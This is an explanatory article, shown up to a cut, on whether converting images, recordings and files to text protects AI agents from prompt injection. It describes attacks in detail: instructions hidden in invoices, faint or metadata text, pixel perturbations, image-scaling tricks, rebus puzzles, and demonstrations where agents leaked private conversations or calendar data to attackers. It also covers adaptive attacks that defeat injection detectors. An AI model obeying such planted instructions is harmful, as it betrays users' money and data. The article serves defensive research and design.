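# Converting images, audio and files to text as a security boundary for AI agents

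## How images, audio and files reach an agent, and how instructions hide in them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model writes text and also takes actions, such as opening web pages, sending messages, moving files and paying bills. Much of the material it works on is not text. A user's mailbox holds photographs, voice messages and scanned contracts, and web pages include pictures. Some agents give this material directly to the model. Others use a separate component to convert it to text first, so the model that chooses the actions receives only text. Images, recordings and files from strangers can contain instructions meant for the agent. Converting them to text might keep those instructions from reaching the model that acts, depending on what the text is allowed to contain and on the kind of attack.

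From here on, the *planner* is the model that chooses the agent's actions. A *transcriber* is any component that turns an image, recording or file into text, such as a captioner, an optical character recognition (OCR) tool, a speech recogniser or a document parser.

### The agent loop and an invoice

*I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is a function that the surrounding software can run, such as reading a mailbox or transferring money. The model, or planner, reads the user's request and writes a call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. The software executes the call and adds the result to the planner's input. The planner then reads the longer input and chooses again, until it reaches the goal or another stopping condition.

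Tool results enter the same input as the user's request. In *AutoDojo*, a test suite for defences, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the user, the model and the software that runs it as trusted, and everything the tools return as untrusted. An adversary may have written a hotel review or an email that a tool returns, and the agent cannot tell from the text alone.

For example, an assistant might manage a small firm's mailbox, with the ability to read mail, look up suppliers in the firm's records and make payments. It receives an email with a photograph of a paper invoice and must decide whether to pay. The invoice lists the supplier's name, invoice number, amount, due date and bank account. The photograph also contains a one-line message to the assistant that the invoice needs no further checks.

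An attack's chance of success depends a good deal on how much the firm's owner has left open. The owner may name the payee, the amount and the account, ask for a payment and leave the assistant to read the details off the invoice, or tell it to do whatever the email requires. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests in this way and found attacks much more successful when the user had left the choice of action to the content. People delegate to an assistant to avoid spelling everything out, so the vulnerable kind of request is also a natural one to make.

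### Why a line in a document can act as an order

*Prompt injection* is content from a third party that makes a model follow the attacker's instruction instead of the user's. Willison coined the term in September 2022 for a weakness that others had already noticed. *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025) explains that the name alludes to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it. Both attacks begin with a developer's mistake of joining trusted instructions and untrusted input into one string.

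Prompt injection resembles SQL injection but lacks its fix. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that databases have parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a request is the command. The database engine never executes what arrives in the other part. Language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far, with no built-in distinction between data and instructions. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it, the model may treat that line as an instruction. David C concludes that developers should limit what a misled model can do, since they may never be able to stop it from being misled.

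Developers use special markers to show which text comes from the system's operator, which from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to give tool output the least authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well a model's internal activity reflects these markers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the marker. The researchers then put a whole conversation inside user markers. The probes still gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and only 2% of being user text.

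That measurement comes from a case study of one model, gpt-oss-20b, though user-style text inside tool markers gave a similar pattern in several others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate, or the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. A caption or transcript normally enters the planner's input labelled as tool output. If wording influences the model more than the label does, the label gives little protection against a caption that reads like a user's request.

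A *jailbreak* differs from prompt injection, though people often confuse the two. It is an input by which the user gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse, such as directions for making a drug. Willison (2024) wrote a post about the confusion, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* records his test, that an attack is prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted text are joined. The techniques overlap, and Ye and colleagues also use "prompt injection" for jailbreaks that imitate a more privileged role. But the victims differ. If the firm's owner uploads a picture with a forbidden question written on it, the owner is the attacker, and the outcome measures the model's training to refuse. The line on the invoice works against the owner, and no model has been trained to refuse to pay a bill. A high success rate for picture jailbreaks is therefore little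 evidence of whether an emailed photograph can redirect a payment.

*A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes a threat in which a hidden instruction makes an invoice-processing assistant replace the vendor's bank account with the attacker's. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack on an independently developed banking assistant. Four automated attack-generating services each made three attempts to get the assistant to pay an attacker through an invoice's fields, and all twelve failed. However, each attempt allowed only one injection, and Zhou and colleagues caution that such a result does not show that an agent is secure.

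Human attackers did better in *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence that turns text into images. They repeatedly came up with the same disguise, a plausible invoice with the attacker's goal at the bottom. On one benchmark task, a compact version worked against all four targeted models when they read it as text, and against three when they read it as an image. In the cases inspected, it also transferred to Claude Opus 4.7 better than more elaborate messages that claimed authority. So little persuasion may have been needed because people expect an invoice to lead to a payment.

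### Three wirings

The photograph can reach the planner by three routes.

In the *direct wiring*, the planner receives images or audio directly. Many agents that operate a computer work this way, using screenshots, and some models accept images, recordings and video. No transcriber converts the input to text first, so the line on the invoice reaches the planner as part of the image.

In the *mixed wiring*, the planner receives both the picture and a caption. Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024) built agents of this type for *VisualWebArena*, a set of 910 web tasks that require looking at pictures. A captioning model described every image on a page, and the software inserted the descriptions into the accessibility tree, a simplified text outline of the page made for assistive technology. The planner received this outline and a screenshot.

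In the *text-only wiring*, the planner gets the outline and the captions but not the screenshot. For the invoice, it gets only a transcriber's account of the photograph.

Koh and colleagues measured how much each input contributed. GPT-4 completed 7.25% of the tasks from the page outline alone and 12.75% when captions were added. GPT-4 with vision completed 15.05% when given captions and a screenshot, and 16.37% when the software also numbered the clickable elements. Human testers completed 88.70%. The models date from 2023 and current agents are far more capable, but in this comparison captions provided much, but not all, of what a text-only planner lacked.

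With the direct wiring, an attacker must influence the planner through the picture, while with the text-only wiring, the attack must still work after the picture is transcribed. The mixed wiring allows both routes, so an attack that fails through the pixels may still succeed through the caption.

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) represent an agent as a graph whose arrows carry the output of one component to the next. Each arrow's weight is the highest attack success rate that its content could produce if no later component came under attack. Suppose that captions promote the attacker's goal in 80% of runs, and that the planner follows the captions half the time. The arrow out of the captioner then has a weight of 0.8 and the arrow out of the planner 0.4. A component makes the agent more robust if the arrow leaving it has a lower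 weight than the arrow entering it. Adding a component that reads only trusted input can lower the weight, but adding one that reads attacked input may give the attacker a new way in. A transcriber has to read the attacked input, so its presence alone is not evidence that the agent is protected.

Text-only planners were first built to make systems more capable, and the idea of separating a trusted planner from an untrusted reader for security came later. *Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022) connected ready-made models for vision, sound and language by having them exchange text, with the aim of gaining new abilities without further training. One of its systems answered questions about a first-person video by turning the video into a written log and treating the task as reading comprehension. In its captioning system, the vision model ranked entries from fixed lists of places,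 objects and image types, and a language model wrote a sentence from the top entries. The captions often left out details such as the colour of a shirt or a facial expression. Koh and colleagues also added captions to raise task success.

### Four kinds of attack

A useful way to sort the attacks is to ask what a perfectly accurate transcriber would make of them.

*Legible injections* are instructions in ordinary language, written or spoken inside an image, recording or file. The line on the invoice, printed in normal type, is one. Accurate transcription doesn't stop it, because an accurate transcriber copies it word for word. *Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used simple examples: a block of text beside a picture, a clip of text spliced into a video, and a synthetic voice inserted into a recording. The instructions asked only for a random string. With no defence,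 Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small model that takes all these media directly, followed them at least partly in 4.8% of cases for images, 18.4% for audio and 29.0% for video.

In the audio tests, the model's accuracy on the user's own question fell from 60.6% to 25.9% when the recording contained an injected command. That drop is far larger than the rate at which the model followed the commands would suggest, so part of the harm may be that an injection keeps the model from answering the user correctly even when it doesn't follow the command.

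Attacks can succeed much more often against agents that take actions. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) placed malicious instructions in on-screen pop-ups, chat messages and emails. On some platforms, the instructions deceived agents that control a whole computer up to 51% of the time, and agents confined to a browser up to 100% of the time. A person watching the screen would usually have noticed them, so the attack relies on the user having delegated the task and gone to do something else.

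*Unnoticed content* is material that machines read but people overlook. On the invoice, the line might be in very pale type along the edge. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) reports an early demonstration that used off-white letters on a white square. The line might also be in the photograph's metadata, the descriptive fields stored in the file but not shown in the picture. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* lists metadata as a hiding place, along with comments in a page's code and accessibility tags. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes audio injections that led agents to harmful actions while remaining imperceptible to the user.

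Here, which parts of the file the transcriber reads matters as much as how accurately it reads them. A text reader that processes only the visible image does not read the metadata, but a file parser that extracts every field passes the hidden line to the planner as plain text, just like the amount due.

*Perturbation attacks* are small computed changes to pixels or sound, hard for people to notice, that change what a model perceives. A photograph of a document can look normal to its owner while the transcriber reports a different account number, or a sentence that is not on the paper. Wu and colleagues altered a single product image on a shopping page, shifting no colour value by more than 16 steps out of 256. The image made up less than 5% of the page's pixels, yet the agents they tested pursued the attacker's goal in up to 67% of cases. Attackers can compute such changes most directly when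 they know the parameters of a component in the agent, because they can then calculate how each pixel affects that component's output. Keeping the parameters secret doesn't guarantee protection, since changes computed on a publicly available model sometimes work on other models too. Transcribers are vulnerable because they are themselves models with errors to exploit, though a perfectly accurate one would be immune. If a captioner's parameters are published, the attacker can use them to compute the changes.

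*False content* contains no instruction. Without the line addressed to the assistant, the invoice could still bill for goods that nobody delivered, or show the attacker's account under a real supplier's name. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The email is dangerous if the approval never happened, and its wording doesn't show whether it did. They built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, with one version of each pair claiming an authority the user had not granted. Two classifiers designed to catch prompt injection could not tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

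These kinds of attack can be combined. A perturbation can make the transcriber output an instruction or a false detail, such as a wrong price. Wu and colleagues included goals in which the agent comes to believe something untrue about a product's colour, price or number of reviews. False content can also reach the agent without a perturbation. If an invoice contains a fraudulent account number, an accurate transcriber will copy it correctly and pass it to the planner.

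## What would make conversion to text a security boundary

Conversion to text is a *filter* if it protects an agent only when the transcriber drops a hostile line or resists an altered image, because it then only lowers the odds that an attack succeeds. A *security boundary* is a limit that holds even if the attacker controls everything on the untrusted side. In the invoice example, the untrusted side is the photograph and the transcriber that reads it. We can test for a boundary by assuming that the attacker writes the transcriber's output and working out what the agent could then do.

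Filters and security boundaries need different evidence. Tests can estimate how often a filter stops the attacks the testers tried. Showing that conversion is a security boundary requires an argument based on how the system is built, and one working counterexample refutes that argument.

### From operating systems to language models

Designers of operating systems faced a similar problem with programs that hold special powers and also process data from strangers. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, used to run with an administrator's full powers. A programming error in almost any part of it could give those powers to someone who had not logged in. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the program in two, a technique called privilege separation. An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. It must send a request to a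 privileged process, the monitor, to perform each of the few operations that need special powers.

Provos and colleagues designed their system on the assumption that an attacker could take complete control of the unprivileged process. Before login, that process has access to an empty directory instead of the file system. It can still send requests to the monitor, which an attacker could use to attack the monitor itself. The monitor therefore accepts only a short list of request types, some of them only once or only at a certain stage of the login, and shuts down if it receives an invalid one. It also limits what it returns. For example, the unprivileged process can obtain a digital signature but not the private key that produces it.

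After the split, about two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special privileges. Provos and colleagues reviewed security flaws in earlier versions and found that the new design would have contained them. One flaw was in an external compression library, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. An attacker who controls the unprivileged process may still exhaust the machine's resources or open local network connections. Designers of a security boundary therefore have to specify which harms it is meant to prevent.

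In an agent, the transcriber corresponds to the unprivileged process and the planner to the monitor. The monitor is ordinary code that reads typed requests, but the planner is a language model that may treat any sentence as an order. Passing the planner an unrestricted caption is rather like letting the unprivileged process send its own commands to the monitor.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and has the tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and the design assumes that it could "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them. To summarise an email, the privileged model asks the controller to fetch it, and the controller stores it under a variable name. The privileged model then requests a summary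 of that variable. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it under a second name and shows it to the user, so the privileged model handles the variable names without reading the email or the summary.

Willison allowed the controller to pass the quarantined model's output to the privileged model only when that output is one of a fixed set of categories, which the controller can check. Other output is withheld because a model that has read a hostile instruction may repeat it or write a modified version. A vision model's caption may carry such an instruction to a planner in the same way.

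Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and the protection fails if one coding mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. It also doesn't stop a hostile summary from misleading the user.

### Four premises

The argument that text conversion protects an agent from a hostile image, recording or file needs four premises:

1. The planner sees only the transcriber's output.
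2. That output cannot carry an instruction.
3. The transcriber has no tools or authority of its own.
4. A false output cannot cause unacceptable harm.

If all four premises hold, an attacker who controls the photograph, and through it the transcriber, cannot make the agent do unacceptable harm. Each premise blocks a different route to that harm, so if one fails, the route it blocked is no longer ruled out.

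If the planner receives the photograph as well as the caption, as in the mixed wiring, the pixels may influence it directly, and even a perfectly restricted caption does not stop an attack carried in the picture. The attacker's words could also reach the planner through smaller leaks, such as a parser's error message that quotes the document or a file name that the sender chose.

If the planner sees only the caption, but the caption is *free text*, meaning output with no limit on its wording, the attacker can no longer reach the planner directly through the pixels. The attacker can still give the planner orders, because the line printed on the invoice reaches it as a sentence in the caption. An attacker who controls the transcriber through a perturbation doesn't need to print the line at all.

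A transcriber with tools can do harm without involving the planner. If the firm's invoice reader can search the mailbox and open web pages to identify suppliers, a hostile photograph might make it send private mail to a stranger while still reporting the correct amount. Access to private data is a risk even when a model has no obvious way to send it, because displaying an image can send data to a stranger's server inside the image's address. Willison therefore also ruled out outgoing links and images wherever untrusted content and private data might mix.

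Finally, suppose that the first three premises hold and the transcriber can report only a number. The attacker can still choose that number. If the assistant pays whatever amount is reported, the firm loses money even though no instruction reached the planner. An attacker can also use false observations to control which part of an existing plan the agent carries out, an attack called branch steering. Whether the harm is acceptable depends on what the agent does with the output. A wrong total in a draft expense report is a nuisance, but the same error in an automatic transfer may be impossible to reverse. No output format can prevent this harm, so the developer has to limit the action or check the value against another source.

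### From free captions to nothing at all

Developers can choose how much a transcriber may pass on. The table lists the outputs from loosest to strictest. A *closed type* is a format whose possible values the developer fixes in advance: a number in a range, yes or no, or one item from a set list. An *opaque value* is data that the planner can pass to a tool by name but cannot read.

| Output | What the planner gets from the invoice | What an attacker who controls the transcriber can still do |
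|---|---|---|
| Free caption or transcript | All the text on the page, including the line about skipping checks | Write any instruction or false detail |
| Cleaned text | The same text, minus whatever a cleaning step took for an instruction | Write an instruction that the cleaner misses, or a false detail |
| Form with text fields | Supplier, invoice number, account and notes, each as text under a label | Put an instruction in any field with room for one |
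| Closed types | An amount within a range, a date, and one supplier from the firm's records | Choose a wrong amount, date or supplier |
| Opaque values | A name for the account number, which it can hand to the payment tool | Choose the account that the tool receives |
| Nothing | No content from the photograph | Nothing through the photograph's content |

Cleaning the converted text does not make it a security boundary, because a filter can miss attacks. *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) describes a pipeline that reads the text in an image, scans the file's metadata and scores each part for trustworthiness. It then rewrites or removes suspicious text and blurs suspicious regions. The paper lists "provable safety" among the pipeline's properties, but it reports a detection rate of 94%, which measures a filter's performance and does not prove safety. If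 each attempt independently had a 6% chance of slipping past, an attacker with twelve attempts would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learned from failures would probably need fewer. The cleaner is also a model that reads the attacker's text, so it belongs on the untrusted side with the transcriber.

Software can check that a form contains every required field, but a text field labelled "supplier" can still hold a sentence. Limits on length and characters help, since an eight-digit invoice number has no room for an instruction. The developer has to judge each field separately, because a single unrestricted notes field lets free text through. Ordinary code must then enforce the limits, as OpenSSH's monitor does, because a model instructed to return only a number may still return something else.

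With closed types, no field can hold the attacker's line from the invoice. The attacker can only choose among values the developer has allowed, so the remaining risk is the harm that the worst of those values could do.

The scale ranks what the planner can read, not how much damage an attacker can do, as opaque values show. If the account number is opaque, the planner can't read any instructions in it, but the payment tool may still send the whole sum to the attacker. If the transcriber can only pick a supplier from the firm's records, and the payment tool looks up the account there, the worst result is paying the wrong known supplier. CaMeL, a later system that Willison credits with fixing a flaw in the Dual LLM pattern, turns the user's command into a program and checks where the data in each step goes.

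Passing on nothing from the photograph stops its content from influencing the agent, but it also removes most of the reason to have an assistant read the mail. The assistant could still pay a sum the firm had already recorded for an order, or leave the invoice for the owner.

### The case for stopping at free text

Many useful tasks need prose. For example, a planner cannot compare the terms of two contracts from a handful of numbers. Converting images, recordings and files to free text also puts them in one format. The developer can then log exactly what the planner received, a person investigating a bad payment can read it, and text detectors can scan it, all more easily than with a screenshot or an audio file.

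*DefenSee* (2025), a defence against jailbreaks, converts an image into a thorough and objective description so that a model can reason mainly in text, where its safety controls are more reliable. This is a good argument for transcription as a defence against jailbreaks, but a weaker one for the invoice, where training a model to refuse offers little help.

Some evidence suggests that a text copy helps against injections too. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) placed a line in document images that dictated the output the attacker wanted, and revised its wording until the model made the attacker's tool call. They then tested a defence in which another model extracted the text of each image, and they supplied that text alongside the image, with a warning before and after the text that the data was untrusted. The attack success rate fell from 47% to 21% against GPT-5.5, from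 47% to 6% against Claude Opus 4.7, and from 85% to 5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the defences they tried, adding extracted text reduced attack success most consistently.

Cleaning the text did not account for that drop. When the extracting model was told to leave out any injections and the planner received no further warning, the attack succeeded 38% of the time against GPT-5.5, 19% against Claude Opus 4.7 and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The warnings may have lowered the success rate more than the cleaning did, although the comparison changed both at once. The model still saw the image in every condition, and Chen and colleagues did not adapt the attack to the defences. The results are encouraging for the mixed wiring against an unprepared attacker, but the experiment didn't test a planner that receives only text.

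Reusing text detectors has worked less well. In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) extracted the text from webpage images containing eight kinds of attack and ran existing detectors on it. On average, DataSentinel caught 2% of the attacks, PromptGuard 7% and PromptArmor 29%. Du and colleagues explain that many of the attacks rely on implicit or visually concealed cues, which leave little to detect in the extracted text. PromptArmor's results partly fit this explanation. It caught more than three quarters of the VPI-Bench attacks, which use written instructions, and none of the attacks that use imperceptible changes to pixels. But it also caught none of the pop-up attacks, which put a visible dialogue window on the page.

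These figures need a correction for a text-only planner, because a pixel change that leaves no trace in the transcript can't be detected there but can't influence the planner either. The remaining danger comes from attacks that put an instruction or a false detail into the transcript, and Du and colleagues' averages do not separate those out. Their study is therefore weak evidence that text-only agents are exposed, but good evidence that little can be inferred about the original image from a clean scan of the transcript.

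### Adaptive attacks on detectors

A detector's results against known attacks can also mislead because they don't show how it performs against an *adaptive attack*, one that the attacker designs or tunes against the specific defence under test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran such attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They assumed, as is usual in security research, that the attacker knows the defence's design and has ample computing power. Depending on the defence, they used gradient calculations, reinforcement learning, an automated search in which a language model rewrote promising attempts, or human attackers. Each automated method proposes candidate attacks, scores the results, keeps the best and tries again. The human attacks came from a competition with more than 500 participants.

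The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences, but Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% against most of the twelve. Two of the defences reword the planner's input, either by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Success rates against these two rose from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to more than 95%. Against a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

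Four of the twelve were detectors that a developer might run on a transcript. The search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many successful injections looked like routine office text and presented the harmful step as company policy. A detector cannot flag such text without also flagging much ordinary correspondence. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having, because they are easy to install and block simple attacks.

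The experiments used text rather than transcripts of images or sound, but the result should carry over to legible injections, since an attacker can print wording that has already passed the detector on an invoice. A poor transcriber might garble that wording, but only by accident.

The test arguably favoured the attacker, who received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Ma and colleagues gave their automated attacker much less information. It was not told which defence the agent used and received only the success rate of each injection. When PIGuard protected an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks never succeeded, but adaptive ones succeeded 28% of the time. Withholding information from attackers seems to help, but that success rate is still high when the tool can pay bills.

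Newer detectors are better on some inputs, but not reliably. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen of them at a setting that allows false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on a benchmark whose format resembled its training data, but 2.1% on a benchmark of agent tool outputs. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on tool outputs, caught 82.2% and 100% on two agent benchmarks but 37.7% on the benchmark that resembled PIGuard's training data. Format alone also affected false alarms. Removing the markup from harmless software documentation cut PIGuard's false alarm rate on it from 24.6% to 5.6%.

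Transcripts are another format, with broken lines from scanned pages and unpunctuated speech. A firm that wanted to scan them would have to test the detector on its own transcripts, because a good score on other text predicts little. Liu used only fixed attacks, so the detection rates are upper limits. Liu describes a detector as "a filter to combine with system-level defenses".

Attack success rates can also hide how many kinds of attack still work. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) groups injections into classes by how the attacker constructs the text. For each class, a tester can measure the share of cases in which the agent withstands the best attacker who uses only that class. The agent's real robustness is the lowest of these shares, since an attacker will choose the class the agent resists least. A test that covers only some classes can therefore overstate robustness but never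 understate it. *AutoPI* cites an earlier study in which PIGuard lowered the attack success rate more than two other defences did, yet removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) is more hopeful about detection. It argues that signals that work by different mechanisms are harder to evade together than a stronger version of any one signal, because the attacker has to defeat them all with the same text. This is compatible with Nasr and colleagues' finding that stacked detectors failed, since their four detectors were more alike than the argument requires. Even so, attacks would still be possible, though harder, and the planner will still read any instruction that gets through.

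*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) concludes more generally that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. It recommends restricting what an agent can do. Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini give this some support. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, also held against the adaptive attacker. That attacker had a small budget and did not know the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a harder test of Progent and CaMeL, in which the attacker knows the policy and looks for gaps in it. The paper leaves open whether such defences would withstand that attacker.

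## Captions and text read from images

Two kinds of tool turn images into text. An optical character recognition (OCR) tool finds the characters in an image and copies them. A captioner is a vision-language model that takes an image and a request and describes what the image shows. Captioners can usually read text too, so a developer may use one model for both jobs. If an image contains an instruction, a simple OCR tool can only copy it or miss it, but a captioner can also obey it.

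### Instructions written in the picture

Public demonstrations followed soon after OpenAI released GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Willison collected three of them in October 2023. In the simplest, a picture of plain text made the model greet the user instead of describing the picture. Johann Rehberger put an instruction in a cartoon robot's speech bubbles. Following it, GPT-4V put a summary of the user's private conversation into the address of an image on Rehberger's server, and the data appeared in the server's logs. Riley Goodside uploaded a square that looked blank but contained off-white text. When he asked what it said, the model replied that it didn't know and advertised a shop's sale.

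GPT-4V received all three pictures directly. A captioner working for a text-only planner would not have had access to the conversation that Rehberger's picture tried to steal, but it could have passed the instruction to a planner that did. Goodside's picture could do its damage by misleading the captioner alone. GPT-4V's reply to that picture was false but contained no instruction, so a detector scanning the reply for injections would have had nothing to find.

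How often a captioner follows commands written in an image depends on the model and the wording. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) reports tests of twelve commands, each placed in large coloured letters on photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned pictures. The model followed the command in 73% to 100% of cases, depending on the wording. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), which used pictures of a tiger, every model tested could report the words in the picture, but only the larger models followed them.

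Among newer models, size is a poor predictor of whether a model obeys commands in an image. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put commands into documents and showed six models images of the pages. One command told the model to replace its answer with a fixed phrase. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model with published parameters, did so in 78% of cases. The other five, which included small commercial models such as GPT-5-nano and Haiku 5.5, did so in about 1% of cases or fewer. The models were answering questions, not writing captions, but the risk for a captioner is similar, since an attacker whose command is obeyed chooses the caption's text.

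A captioner that doesn't obey a planted command may still pass it on to the model that reads the caption. Liu and colleagues also asked three of the models to copy out the planted passage without carrying it out. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite copied between 91% and 98% of the commands in page images, depending on the type, Qwen3-VL-8B between 67% and 76%, and GPT-5-nano between 37% and 54%. In this set of tests, Gemini never obeyed the replacement command when it appeared in an image, but copied it out 96% of the time. If Gemini were converting images to text for a text-only planner, its accuracy would help the attacker by passing the command to the planner.

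The same researchers then tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 89 documents containing commands to add a marker to the answer or format it in a certain way. The model followed the commands 1.1% of the time when it received page images, 41.8% when it received text that an OCR tool had read from those images, and 71.0% when it received the original text. For this model and these commands, converting the images to text made the attack much more likely to succeed.

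Reading errors gave little protection. When Liu and colleagues corrected the OCR tool's mistakes in the commands, the model reproduced the attacker's marker exactly more often, but it obeyed the commands only about 3 percentage points more often, a difference that may be due to chance. The gap between images and text depends on the set-up. With different wording and the command on its own page, the same model obeyed page images far more often. The result is still direct evidence against the idea that extracting text from an image makes it safer.

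Qwen3-VL-8B stopped carrying out commands to add a marker or change the format when the researchers rewrote them as neutral descriptions that still contained the marker. This held for both text and images. A captioner might therefore be safer if it reported that an invoice carries a note about skipping checks without quoting the note. But this works only while the captioner behaves as intended, so it is a filter rather than a security boundary. It also suits general descriptions better than invoices, where the planner needs the exact account number.

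Some evidence from agents supports this. Cao and colleagues put each malicious instruction both on the screen and in the page's underlying code, so agents that read the page as text received it too. One of their browser agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, a language model that doesn't accept images. On the imitation shopping, travel and news sites, it attempted the attacker's task every time and completed it in 75% to 83% of cases. In email, it completed the task in 42% of cases. The agent got the instructions from the page's code rather than from a transcribed image, but an accurate transcription of a screenshot would have given it the same words.

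### Text that software reads and people miss

An image can contain instructions that a user doesn't see and so can't remove. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a rival browser. Comet's users can take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. The researchers wrote instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background, so that people could barely see them. The assistant read the text, treated it as part of the user's request and used its browser tools as the text directed.

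Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used OCR but could not confirm it, because the browser's code is not public. If it did, the attack survived the kind of conversion that might have protected the model. They reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published the details on 21 October. They also tested Fellou, another browser with an AI assistant. It showed some resistance to hidden text but followed instructions in visible text on a page, and the user only had to ask it to open the page.

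Software that resizes images can also create text in them. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report from the security company Trail of Bits, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show an instruction once software shrinks them. Many AI products shrink large images before a model sees them. The software computes each pixel of the smaller copy from several original pixels, using a fixed formula that gives some more weight than others. An attacker who knows the formula can arrange the original pixels so that lettering appears only in the smaller copy.

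The company's researchers used such a picture against Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for Google's Gemini models. They had connected it to Zapier, which links applications, in a default configuration that approved every tool call without asking. After the user uploaded the picture, the agent sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Similar pictures worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the agent service Genspark, and Google's developer site Vertex AI Studio. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture but gave the model the shrunken one.

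The demonstrations involved models that take images directly, but a transcriber that shrinks its input has the same weakness. If a developer runs a text reader on the original as a safety check and then sends a smaller copy to a captioner, the check doesn't cover the image the captioner reads. Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If developers must transform an image, it recommends showing the user the version the model receives. It doesn't recommend searching for the safest shrinking formula, because the attack isn't confined to the common ones. It considers requiring the user's confirmation before any sensitive action a stronger defence than any of these measures.

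Any processing before transcription, including shrinking an image, can change what the transcriber reads. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat, 2025), the abstract of a conference talk on the shrinking attack, lists audio transformations and dithering (imitating colours with patterns of dots) as other steps that could carry injections.

### Instructions drawn as puzzles

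An attacker can also write instructions as a rebus, a puzzle in which pictures stand for words. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* demonstrates this. Given pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe, a model wrote a program to print "Hello, world". Other rows of icons led models to read or delete a file. NVIDIA's researchers attribute this to designs that process image and text together from the first layers, and to training that rewards models for solving visual puzzles. A filter that checks for written instructions misses these because the picture contains no text.

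A captioner might remove this attack by describing the image literally. If it reports a printer, a person waving and a globe, the planner receives a list of objects and no command. *Hidden Meanings in Plain Sight* (2026), which introduces a test of rebus solving, offers some indirect support. Its instructions tell the model not to read the picture literally and include worked examples, which suggests that models don't reliably look for a hidden phrase unless asked. However, NVIDIA's demonstrations show that some models do look for one without being asked.

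The protection is therefore uncertain. A captioner built on a strong reasoning model might solve the puzzle and pass the answer to the planner as an ordinary sentence. The planner might also solve it from the list of objects. NVIDIA reports demonstrations without success rates and did not put a captioner between the picture and the model that acted. Conversion to text seems more likely to weaken this attack than any other that uses images, but this is inferred rather than tested.

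### Altered pixels and false captions

Wu and colleagues measured how a false caption affects a whole agent. They altered one image per page by at most 16 colour steps. Their study, first published in June 2024 and later revised and retitled, contains 200 tasks on copies of a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. They based each one on a task that an agent had completed without interference. Some attacks aimed to give the agent a false belief, and others to change its goal, for example by making it put the attacker's product in the basket.

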